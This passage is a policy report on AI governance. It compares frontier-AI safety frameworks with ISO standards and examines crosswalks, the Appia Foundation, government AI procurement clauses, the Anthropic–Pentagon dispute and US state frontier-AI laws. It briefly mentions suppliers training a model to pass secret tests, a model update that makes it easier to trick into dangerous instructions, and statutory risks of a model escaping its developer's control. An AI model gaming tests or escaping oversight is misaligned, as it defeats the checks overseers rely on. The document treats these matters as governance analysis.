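| Finding risks | A broad procedure for finding risks, without a fixed list | Usually a fixed list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons |
| Setting limits | Severity and likelihood, often with numbers in high-risk industries | Capabilities described in words, with little explicit mention of likelihood |
| Analysing a danger | Several complementary techniques | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with early warnings that trigger deeper study |
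| After adding safeguards | Assess the remaining risk and add more safeguards if necessary | Only some companies describe this step, among them Meta and Microsoft |
| Incident reports and outside testing | General standards rarely cover them | Several frameworks do |

Aircraft designers must keep failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing below one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The AI companies' thresholds contain nothing this exact. Ziosi and colleagues observe that it is unclear whether the levels within one framework even correspond to equal amounts of risk, so a "High" rating in biology might be more or less worrying than a "High" rating in cybersecurity.

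Companies could reasonably reply that nobody has a record of attacks enabled by AI models comparable to aviation's records of many millions of flights. A precise number with little evidence behind it could be more misleading than a careful description. But a company can explain how it gets from a test score to an estimate of harm without claiming great precision, and most frameworks leave that step implicit.

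The companies' frameworks contain practices that the standards could borrow. Anthropic and Microsoft described quick checks for signs of a dangerous capability, followed by a fuller assessment if the signs appeared. The ISO/IEC guide on including safety in standards explains risk analysis in detail but does not mention such early checks. Some companies' frameworks also cover reporting serious incidents, which general standards such as ISO 31000 don't explicitly address.

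Ziosi and colleagues write that more recent proposals for managing frontier risk build indirectly on both standards and company frameworks, often without saying so. This makes the proposals harder to maintain. If a proposal uses ISO's definition of risk without citing it and ISO later revises the definition, readers can't tell that the proposal depends on it. Some companies did explain where an idea came from. Anthropic, for example, said it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

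The comparison used the frameworks as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's safety cases and Anthropic's Risk Reports have since brought the two companies closer to the standards' requirement that organisations justify how they treat a risk.

### What fifty standards experts said

If standards bodies have better procedures for consistency, they could write the rules for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about how well that might work, with fairness in large language models as the case study. The interviewees included people who use standards or write competing documents, because members of standards bodies have an interest in their own institutions doing the work. Interviewees generally thought the standards bodies had strong reputations and could play some role, but Roberts and Ziosi identified four problems.

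Few companies adopt the standards, with the exception of ISO/IEC 42001. The interviewees attributed the low uptake partly to competing guidance from government institutes and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. A company can also choose the document with the least demanding requirements.

Standards bodies are also badly placed to settle disagreements about values. Their committees resolve disputes on technical grounds, but people and legislatures disagree about what fairness means. Under the American four-fifths rule, regulators suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee noted that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

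Participation is unequal. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society groups, small firms and countries in the Global South often cannot afford to take part fully. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some large companies place experts on several national committees, which weakens the one-vote-per-country safeguard.

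Finally, the process is slow. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity came about seven months after its first High one. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but these procedures give industry more influence and the committees less time for scrutiny. Wider participation can also slow the work, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions the group had almost settled.

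The four problems may not apply equally to the dangers in the companies' frameworks, which differ from fairness. Adoption and speed would probably still be problems. Disagreements about values may be less severe for biological weapons, since no participant wants an attack to succeed, though a committee would still have to decide how small a chance of a successful attack is acceptable. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than it is for fairness, because experts from 45 countries can discuss biased hiring software openly but could hardly circulate a detailed test for making a pathogen.

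Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems that a committee can address with general procedures and management rules. Faster partners, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. For instance, a standard could require a company to test its models for bias, and a specification from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, could supply the test.

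The internet offers a precedent for replacing standards bodies with faster organisations. ISO tried to write internet standards, but engineers preferred those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Every company had its own reasons to agree on common protocols, though, because computers that use different ones can't communicate. Two AI models can work well with different safety rules, so companies need outside pressure to adopt common rules. Standards bodies can supply that pressure through their existing certification and links with regulators.

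The proposal resembles the rule ISO and IEC apply to their own documents, which allows specifications to compete in unsettled areas but not to conflict with a full standard, but outside partners don't have to follow that rule. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, another consortium, both have liaisons with the AI committee, but the committee's ties to the government institutes that test frontier models appeared weak. Without such ties, a specification could diverge from the standard it was supposed to explain.

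### Crosswalks create no duty to stay similar

When two organisations won't share a text, someone can still write a crosswalk, which maps one text onto the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. A crosswalk between the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 could help a company avoid doing the same work twice. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) summarise a discussion in which participants suggested mapping national frameworks to the NIST framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001. Firms could then see that complying with one largely satisfies the others.

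When following one framework only "largely" satisfies another, the gaps can add up across several frameworks. Suppose following framework B satisfies eight of the ten provisions in framework A, and following framework C satisfies eight of the ten in B. Following C may satisfy only six of the provisions in A, because the gaps can fall in different places. The match may also work in only one direction. If A requires a risk assessment and B requires one with outside review, complying with B satisfies A's requirement, but not the reverse.

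The bigger weakness of a crosswalk is that it doesn't oblige either organisation to keep the matched provisions similar, or even to tell the other when they diverge. It records only that the provisions were similar when its compiler read them. If, for example, ISO and IEC changed the requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches NIST's guidance on assigning responsibility, the row matching the two would become wrong without anyone having broken a promise.

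Crosswalks may still create some pressure to keep documents consistent. If thousands of companies rely on a match between two texts to save work, they have a reason to object when either owner proposes a change that would break it. The owners could also promise to notify each other before changing a matched provision, and name someone to update the table. ISO committees already do something similar through liaison.

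*Decoding AI Governance*, the report at the centre of Tanner and colleagues' discussion, sorts governance documents into layers by how abstract they are. It counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. It also distinguishes "anchors", which provide a foundation for other documents, from "hooks", which build on anchors. One document can be both. The OECD's reporting system for the Hiroshima code is an anchor for documents on identifying and managing risks, and a hook when it connects to transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

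The report argues that AI governance can remain coherent if its documents are well connected, even if they don't converge. That is plausible for terminology but doubtful for thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic could both link their frameworks to the OECD principles and still disagree about when to stop developing a model, because the principles are too general to settle that. Participants also warned of "anchor inflation", in which people call so many documents foundational that the label stops being useful. Floridi sees a similar danger in repeated declarations. Participants asked for the maps to be continually updated, since AI governance can change within a week.

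One participant suggested aiming for interoperability only where systems exchange information, and compatibility where organisations have different rules. For safety frameworks, this could mean reporting test results in the same terms while letting each company set its own threshold. Outsiders could then at least see which differences between companies came from the evidence and which from the rules.

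### The Appia Foundation's specifications

The Appia Foundation is the closest thing so far to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. Appia's thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the chip designer Arm, manufacturers such as Siemens, and companies that test or insure AI systems. They plan to turn international standards into free public specifications that an assessor can check systems against. One layer will explain what a standard or law requires, and another will explain how to assess whether a system meets it.

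Appia's most original feature is what it calls evidence pass-through. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to personnel software and the employer configures it. Each would remain accountable for the part it controls and supply evidence for it, which the others could rely on without repeating the tests.

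This would be a stronger link than a crosswalk because other companies' evidence would depend on it. If the model's developer changed the model, the employer could no longer be sure the old tests applied, and would have good reason to demand notice and new results. But Appia itself would not impose a legal duty, so a contract or regulation would have to make the specifications compulsory. The Appia Foundation describes conformity with its specifications as "a technical result, not a legal status", and leaves it to each law or legal authority to decide whether the evidence is enough.

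In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it expects Appia to help create a shared technical language that would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. OpenAI also says it takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the company as largely absent from standards work. OpenAI may have become more active since the interviews, or its involvement may have been too slight for the interviewees to notice.

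Clubic points out that the founders include suppliers of models, platforms and chips, who will be writing rules they must follow themselves. Appia plans an advisory board drawn from universities, governments and civil society, but Appia's members will write the specifications. Anthropic and Meta are not among the founders, so some of the sharpest differences between company frameworks would remain even if every founder followed the specifications.

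Appia also faces a harder problem with frontier AI than with recruitment software. It plans to translate existing standards into tests, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no threshold for help with biological weapons or for cyberattacks. Appia's members would have to agree on one themselves or take it from a company's framework. After the launch, the foundation said its specifications were still being drafted.

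## Can model contracts spread the same safety terms from deal to deal?

Appia leaves it to contracts and regulations to make its specifications compulsory. A contract can do this without a new law, but if every buyer wrote its own testing duty, those duties would be no more consistent than the companies' frameworks. A template keeps the wording the same from deal to deal, but whether the wording keeps the same meaning depends largely on whether anyone maintains the template once people start copying it.

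### Why lawyers reuse standard terms

Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, two American law professors, explained the appeal of standard terms in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997). A term that many firms have already used is cheap to draft because a lawyer can copy it. Its meaning is also more certain, since courts may have ruled on it and other lawyers know how it works. Kahan and Klausner call these learning benefits. A term also has what they call network benefits if other firms will keep using it. When a court later interprets the wording in another firm's dispute, every firm with the same wording learns what its own contract means without paying for the lawsuit.

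Both benefits would apply to AI safety terms. A hospital that buys from twenty AI suppliers could use one procedure for incident reports if all twenty contracts set the same deadline and defined "incident" the same way. With twenty different clauses, its staff would have to look up the right contract during an emergency.

The same benefits can keep a poor term in use. Suppose a better clause on incident reports would save each buyer $10,000 per contract, but reviewing unfamiliar wording costs $15,000 in legal fees. A buyer who switches alone loses $5,000. If enough others switched to cut the review cost to $2,000, each buyer would gain $8,000. Buyers may therefore keep a familiar clause for years even though they all consider it worse. A stronger safety term could spread quickly once enough buyers had adopted it.

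### ISDA's template and its committees

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, publishes the master agreement used for most privately negotiated derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It has issued three main versions, in 1987, 1992 and 2002. The parties leave the printed text alone and write any changes in a separate schedule, so a reader can easily see how a deal differs from the standard. Many firms kept using the 1992 version long after 2002, but everyone could tell from the version's date which text they had.

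Even this template has produced different results in court. One section lets a party withhold payments while the other is in default. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a New York bankruptcy judge ruled that a company could not rely on the section to withhold payments from Lehman indefinitely. The English Court of Appeal later held that the section could suspend payments for as long as the default lasted. The New York ruling rested on American bankruptcy law, so the difference was not just about how to read the section. But traders needed certainty, and in 2014 ISDA published an optional amendment that lets the parties limit how long payments can be withheld.

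ISDA also set up a faster way to settle some questions. In a credit default swap, one party pays the other if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a missed payment. Before 2009, each pair of parties had to agree on whether a credit event had happened, so a bank could have to pay out on one contract without being able to collect on a matching one. Since then, Determinations Committees have decided the question once for every contract that incorporates their rulings. As originally designed, each committee had ten voting members from dealers and five from investment firms. It needed an 80% majority to decide the most important questions, and an outside panel reviewed those on which it fell short.

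Greece's debt restructuring shows how this works. On 1 March 2012 the European committee decided that no credit event had yet occurred. Eight days later it decided unanimously that one had, because Greece had used a new legal power to force unwilling bondholders into the deal. Committee members may hold contracts whose value depends on their own ruling, which is a conflict of interest, but the ruling gave the market a single answer.

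More than 2,000 firms accepted the committees by signing a protocol, a document in which a firm agrees to amend its existing contracts with every other firm that signs. Without a protocol, revising a template normally leaves signed contracts unchanged.

AI contracts could use something similar. If a developer updated a widely used model, a committee could decide once whether the update had weakened its safeguards, so hundreds of buyers would not each have to argue the point. Agreeing on a template would be harder than in derivatives, though. A derivatives dealer buys protection in some deals and sells it in others, so it gains little from a contract that favours one side. An AI developer is nearly always the supplier and a government agency nearly always the buyer, so each has reason to write its own template and push the other to accept it.

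### The pari passu clause in government bonds

For more than a century, governments that borrowed abroad promised that their bonds would rank *pari passu*, Latin for "in equal step", with their other debts. Almost everyone copied the clause from earlier bonds, and hardly anyone worried about what it meant until investors went to court over it.

The clause had two main readings. Suppose a country stops paying its debts, and holders of 90% of its bonds accept new bonds worth less, while the holdouts, who own the other 10%, refuse. If the clause concerns only legal rank, the country must not rank the holdouts' claims lower by law, but it can pay the new bonds and leave the holdouts to sue. If the clause concerns payment, the country cannot pay the new bonds unless it also pays the holdouts what it owes them. The second reading makes refusing a restructuring much more attractive, so fewer investors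 would accept one.

In 2000 a court in Brussels adopted the payment reading in a case against Peru. The investment fund Elliott had bought Peruvian debt for about $11 million, and the ruling blocked Peru's payments to its other bondholders until Peru settled with Elliott for more than $50 million. Many lawyers thought the court had misunderstood the clause, but they did not rewrite it at once.

For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott examined more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners to find out what the lawyers did instead. The great majority of contracts issued after the Brussels ruling made almost no attempt to clarify the clause. The lawyers they interviewed agreed the court was wrong but gave different accounts of the clause's purpose. Gulati and Scott attribute the inertia largely to the way big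 law firms work. These firms make money from a high volume of similar deals, and no client wants to pay for a redesign that would benefit the whole market. A drafter who changed the wording might also seem to admit that the old wording meant what the Brussels court said.

In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), Stephen Choi, Gulati and Scott found that the wording had also changed in small ways over decades of copying. Some clauses mentioned only rank, while others referred to payment. There was little sign that drafters had chosen between these versions deliberately, but judges ordinarily assume that sophisticated parties choose their words with care. Choi, Gulati and Scott argue that a clause can lose its meaning through repeated copying, and that an accidental difference in wording can then give someone grounds for a lawsuit.

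The clause in Argentina's bonds referred to "payment obligations", and in 2012 a federal appeals court in New York relied partly on that phrase to uphold an order in favour of NML, a fund connected with Elliott. The order barred Argentina from paying the investors who had accepted its new bonds unless it also paid NML in full, and in July 2014 Argentina defaulted again. The next month the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a new model clause that expressly ruled out the payment reading. Most new international government bonds soon used it, but older bonds kept their original wording.

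The market therefore corrected the pari passu clause 14 years after the Brussels ruling, and after a second, much larger loss. ISDA took about two years to respond to the English Court of Appeal's ruling on withheld payments. The two problems were not equally difficult, but derivatives traders also knew who was responsible for their contract's text, whereas no one was responsible for the pari passu clause.

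### Two government templates for buying AI

Governments have written two of the most detailed templates for AI contracts. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first version of the European Union's template in September 2023 and an update on 5 March 2025, after the EU AI Act had become law. The template has one version for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk and a "light" version for others that may still affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the clauses are not binding and that the Commission has not officially endorsed them.

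The American template comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a second in June and a final clause on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", in effect a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA has promised to take public comment again before it makes the regulation. Companies can avoid the clause by not selling to the government, but those that want the business have limited room to negotiate.

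The final clause is much narrower than the first draft, which covered AI capabilities in general. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only if a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. If a contractor uses a chatbot only for its own office work, the clause drops out of the contract automatically.

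The table compares the main safety terms. The European column draws on Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* and on criticism of the clauses by Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement. The American column draws mainly on FedScoop and on Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

| | EU clauses for high-risk systems, 2025 | GSA clause, September 2026 |
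|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A twelve-step process with testing, documentation and monitoring throughout the contract | Mostly duties to protect data; "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Testing and audit | A formal assessment before delivery, and detailed audit terms | The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses |
| Incidents | "Immediate" corrective action | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |
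| Changes to the model | Monitoring during the contract, and optionally after it | Thirty days' notice before adding or replacing a model; seven days to report weaker safeguards |
| Standards cited | For record-keeping, the "state of the art" and recognised standards "if available" | NIST's risk framework, to identify which suppliers have duties; federal rules on cloud security |
| Upstream suppliers | Terms on third-party data, with promises of compensation in both directions | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; the main contractor stays responsible |

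The European clauses mainly protect people affected by a public body's decisions, such as applicants for a benefit. The American clause mainly protects the government's data and its ability to keep working when a supplier changes something, so it has more exact notice requirements. The European clauses cover more of the system's development.

Suppose a developer's update makes its model easier to trick into giving dangerous instructions. Under the GSA clause, the contractor must tell the government within seven days, because the change materially decreases "safety guardrails". Under the European clauses, the result would depend on what the buyer had written into the contract about robustness and safety. If it had written nothing specific, the parties could argue about whether the model still met an "appropriate" level.

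Both templates give the buyer ways to check a system, but neither sets a pass mark. Two American agencies could test the same model for "safety" with different questions and reach opposite conclusions. The March draft also let the government keep its tests secret, even from the contractor whose system it was testing. Secrecy stops suppliers from training a model to pass, but other buyers learn little from a result if they don't know what the agency tested.

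One template may complicate the other for a company that sells to both governments. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. Changes made for the EU AI Act would probably count. A supplier that follows the European clauses could therefore have to report this to its American customer as possible foreign influence. The rule doesn't ban such changes, but it may discourage suppliers from offering both governments the same system.

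### Versions, leftovers and interpretation

GSA wrote three substantially different versions of its clause in under seven months. The March draft banned foreign AI components. The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for American models, divided suppliers into four roles, and gave each role its own duties. The final clause ties duties to tasks described in the NIST framework rather than to supplier roles.

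Mondaq points out that the final clause still refers to the four roles, although GSA removed their definitions and the separate duties attached to them. GSA can easily fix this in the formal regulation. If contractors copy the clause into agreements with their own suppliers before then, they will copy the undefined terms too, and someone may later have to guess what those terms were for, much as happened with the pari passu clause.

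GSA also has some of the tools that make ISDA's template manageable. It owns the text and can make the same change to many contracts at once. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, describes GSA's plan to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts that federal agencies buy from. GSA amends these contracts through "mass modifications", which work much like an ISDA protocol. American contract appeals boards and courts publish decisions on government contracts, so disputes over words such as "material" should gradually produce an accepted reading.

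The European clauses have an owner too, but no similar body to settle their meaning. Buyers choose the provisions they want, and disputes normally go to the courts of whichever country's law governs the contract. The group behind the clauses encourages public bodies to report when they use them. At the time of the 2025 update, the register that collects these reports listed more than 900 uses of AI in the public sector, but that total doesn't show how many contracts contained the clauses. Without that number, it is hard to know whether the network benefits that Kahan and Klausner describe have begun to appear.

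Wall describes the European clauses as quickly becoming a reliable source of best practice for private companies as well, though he gives no figures. He advises companies to take only what they need, because even the light version may be excessive for a tool that writes marketing copy. A vendor could meet some of the requirements through its existing security terms or a quality management certificate. This is sensible advice for each buyer, but it means that two contracts "based on" the European clauses may have few safety terms in common.

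### The blank annexes in the European clauses

Sanchez-Graells makes a more basic objection in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calling the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". The clauses require the parties to agree on levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leave the levels to two annexes. In the 2023 version, the annex on accuracy was blank and the annex on robustness and security was nearly blank. The 2025 update mostly tightened the references to the AI Act and did not fill in the annexes.

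For example, a city might buy software that sorts applications for housing support. The software classifies 95% of them correctly at first, but only 88% after a year. If the city wrote a minimum of 90% in the annex, the supplier has broken the contract. If the city left the annex blank, it has to show that 88% is inappropriate for this kind of software, and the supplier's experts will probably know more about that than the city's do.

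Sanchez-Graells calls the underlying problem "regulatory tunnelling". Legislators leave the details to standards, the contract gives the supplier duties that refer to those standards, and the important choices end up with standards committees or with the suppliers who negotiate the annexes. The public buyer then has to accept rules written by others. A highly skilled buyer could fill in the annexes well, but it would probably have thought of similar terms without the template. A less skilled buyer may sign the clauses and believe that it has dealt with the risks. Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to approve public bodies' AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

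His criticism also applies to the choice between the two versions. In 2023 he found that the light version lacked default terms on quality management, formal assessment, corrective action and audit. A buyer who started from it might never notice they were missing. But Wall lists corrective action in both 2025 versions, so that gap may since have narrowed.

The best defence of the clauses is that public bodies were already buying AI and could not wait for standards. The first European standard for the AI Act came almost three years after the first version of the clauses. A city that signed a contract in 2024 had no European standard to cite, but the template at least reminded it to ask about accuracy, records and human oversight. The wording also allows for later improvement, because a supplier that must follow recognised standards "if available" may have to follow new ones as they appear.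 This works like an undated reference and carries the same risk.

The reply justifies having a template early, but it doesn't justify leaving the annexes blank in 2025. Sanchez-Graells himself suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would not require a new authority. Cities that chose the same option, such as a set of accuracy terms for software that sorts applications, would then have comparable contracts. Somebody would have to pay for the library and keep it current, but no city has much reason to start, since each would benefit from work that another had funded.

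### Suppliers who have signed nothing

Many companies that sell AI did not build the model inside their product. If an agency buys a chatbot from a contractor that rents its model from a developer, the agency has no contract with the developer. The contractor must therefore include the agency's terms in its own agreement with the developer, a practice lawyers call flow-down. Otherwise the contractor could owe the agency a report on an incident that the developer has no duty to tell the contractor about.

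The GSA clause partly allows for the contractor's limited power over the developer. If a developer decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of hearing about it and make its best efforts to provide the replacement, so it doesn't have to promise more warning than it receives. But the contractor remains responsible for following the clause even where it doesn't control the model, which gives it good reason to ask the developer for better terms. A small contractor may find that a large developer refuses to change its standard agreement.

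Flow-down clauses don't work when the contractor and the model's developer have no agreement to add them to. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer may never know that a contractor is using it. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA in August 2026 that the proposed flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable. FedScoop reported that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

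GSA largely accepted this argument. In the final clause, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that publishes a model but never sees the data would usually have none. Contractors also don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights. That exception doesn't cover open-weight models, perhaps because nobody outside the developer can inspect what went into them.

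The change makes the clause workable but leaves a safety gap. A flaw in a model's training can cause harm even if its developer never handles government data, and a contractor that downloads the model has to find the flaw itself.

Under a responsible AI licence, the developer attaches conditions to a model, and anyone who downloads it must accept them. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, prohibited a list of harmful uses. It also required anyone who passed the model on, or built another from it, to impose the same restrictions on the next user, so the terms can reach people who have no direct contact with the original developers.

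These licences have spread widely, but their terms have begun to vary. McDuff and colleagues, in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. They found developers adapting the restrictions to their own purposes and argued for more standard wording, because a confusing mixture of licences could weaken all of them. They accepted that some variety is useful, since a medical model may need restrictions that an image generator does not. They therefore proposed "standardized customization", in which developers would choose from a common set of clauses.

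Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. A licence gives the developer a right to sue, but the developer must first discover the misuse and identify the person responsible. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to commit fraud. The restrictions matter more to established companies, whose lawyers read licences and whose customers could ask about them.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

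A supplier can also put its own safety norms into its contracts, but a powerful buyer may refuse them. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, restricted some uses of its model Claude. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to remove most of its restrictions for military users, but it insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

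Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for illegal surveillance and that Congress and the courts, not a software supplier, should decide what the military may do. An army can't easily plan around a product whose seller might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law had not caught up with surveillance, because AI can take scattered data that the government may legally buy and assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. A use could therefore be lawful only because legislators had not yet considered it.

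Neither side gave way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but it did not claim that the Pentagon had to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. That contract allowed the use of OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons largely by referring to existing law and policy.

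GSA released its first draft clause a week later, on 6 March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the draft to the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The draft would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". One agency's demand in one negotiation could thus have become a standard term across civilian government.

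The second provision would have created a problem for safety frameworks, because a voluntary policy is discretionary almost by definition. Unless a law required a developer's filter on requests for help with biological weapons, a contractor might have had to switch it off for government users. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could have stayed even if a filter with the same purpose had to be removed. Few government employees would want to ask for such help, but an intruder who took over an employee's account could also have used the model without the filter.

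Suppliers objected to much of the draft, and GSA changed it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June GSA had pulled back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. The suppliers had more influence together in a public consultation on a template than Anthropic had alone in a private negotiation.

GSA also kept the rule that the final clause prevails over a supplier's terms of service or policies if they conflict. A company can still apply its own restrictions where GSA's text does not contradict them, but GSA can limit those restrictions further by revising the text. It could also strengthen safety terms across a large market this way, as it has already done by requiring every covered contractor to report weakened safeguards within seven days.

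## What happens when laws refer to voluntary frameworks?

GSA can set terms only for companies that want government business. Lawmakers can regulate other developers too, and since 2025 several legislatures have based laws on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A European Union code specifies what a framework should contain. Illinois will also require outside audits, while California has created a voluntary system of outside assessment.

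The wording of the American laws in the table comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Main duty | Who is covered | In force | Maximum penalty |
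|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics | The same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
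| Illinois, SB 315 | California's duty, plus a yearly "independent audit of compliance" | The same | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 | The same as New York |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Adopt a state-of-the-art framework that covers at least four kinds of risk | Companies that sign; the AI Act behind the Code presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are covered | The Act's duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

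A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules for the most capable models but not under the American laws. The states also give developers with less revenue lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new frontier model. In California and New York, however, the penalty clauses for these duties name only large developers.

### One template in three states

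The three state laws share most of their text. Each defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

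Lawyers disagree about how uniform the resulting state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The laws' shared definitions support the first description, and the extra duties in New York and Illinois support the second.

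Some of the agreement is deliberate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The state also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which brought them closer to California's cap.

Where state laws still differ, a company can sometimes comply with all of them by following the strictest. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours meets every deadline, so developers may end up following the shorter deadline even in California.

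The laws also contain a stronger version of the crosswalks that standards bodies use. California's emergency services office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then comply with California's rule by following the federal one, but if it chooses to do so, breaking the federal rule also violates the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the equivalence test, whereas the compiler of an ordinary crosswalk has no duty to correct it. New York has a similar arrangement.

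This mechanism covers incident reports but not thresholds. A Californian framework must describe the thresholds its developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the legislature set no threshold itself. It did define the harm, which matters because companies' definitions vary so much. An attack that killed several hundred people would exceed the statutory figure of 50, but OpenAI and Anthropic generally set a much higher minimum.

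The law also sets part of a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Developers must still set the other parts of a threshold themselves.

### Precise promises cost more to break

Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for not following its own framework, but the risk of a penalty depends on what the developer wrote. Suppose two companies test their models about every three months. One promises to test "at least every three months" and the other "periodically". If both finish a round three days after the three-month mark, only the company with the precise promise has clearly broken its framework. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 had no legal consequences. A similar lapse under a framework covered by SB 53 could lead to a penalty, although probably a small one because the amount depends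 on the severity of the violation.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have left less room for vagueness by requiring a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The enacted law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" restores some of the pressure to be specific, but a company could write several detailed pages about its process without committing to any particular result.

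The fines are small compared with the revenue at stake. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. If following its framework meant delaying a profitable model for a month, the maximum penalty for a single violation would hardly affect its decision. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general could do more damage by alarming customers, investors and the company's own safety staff, some of whom the law protects if they report violations.

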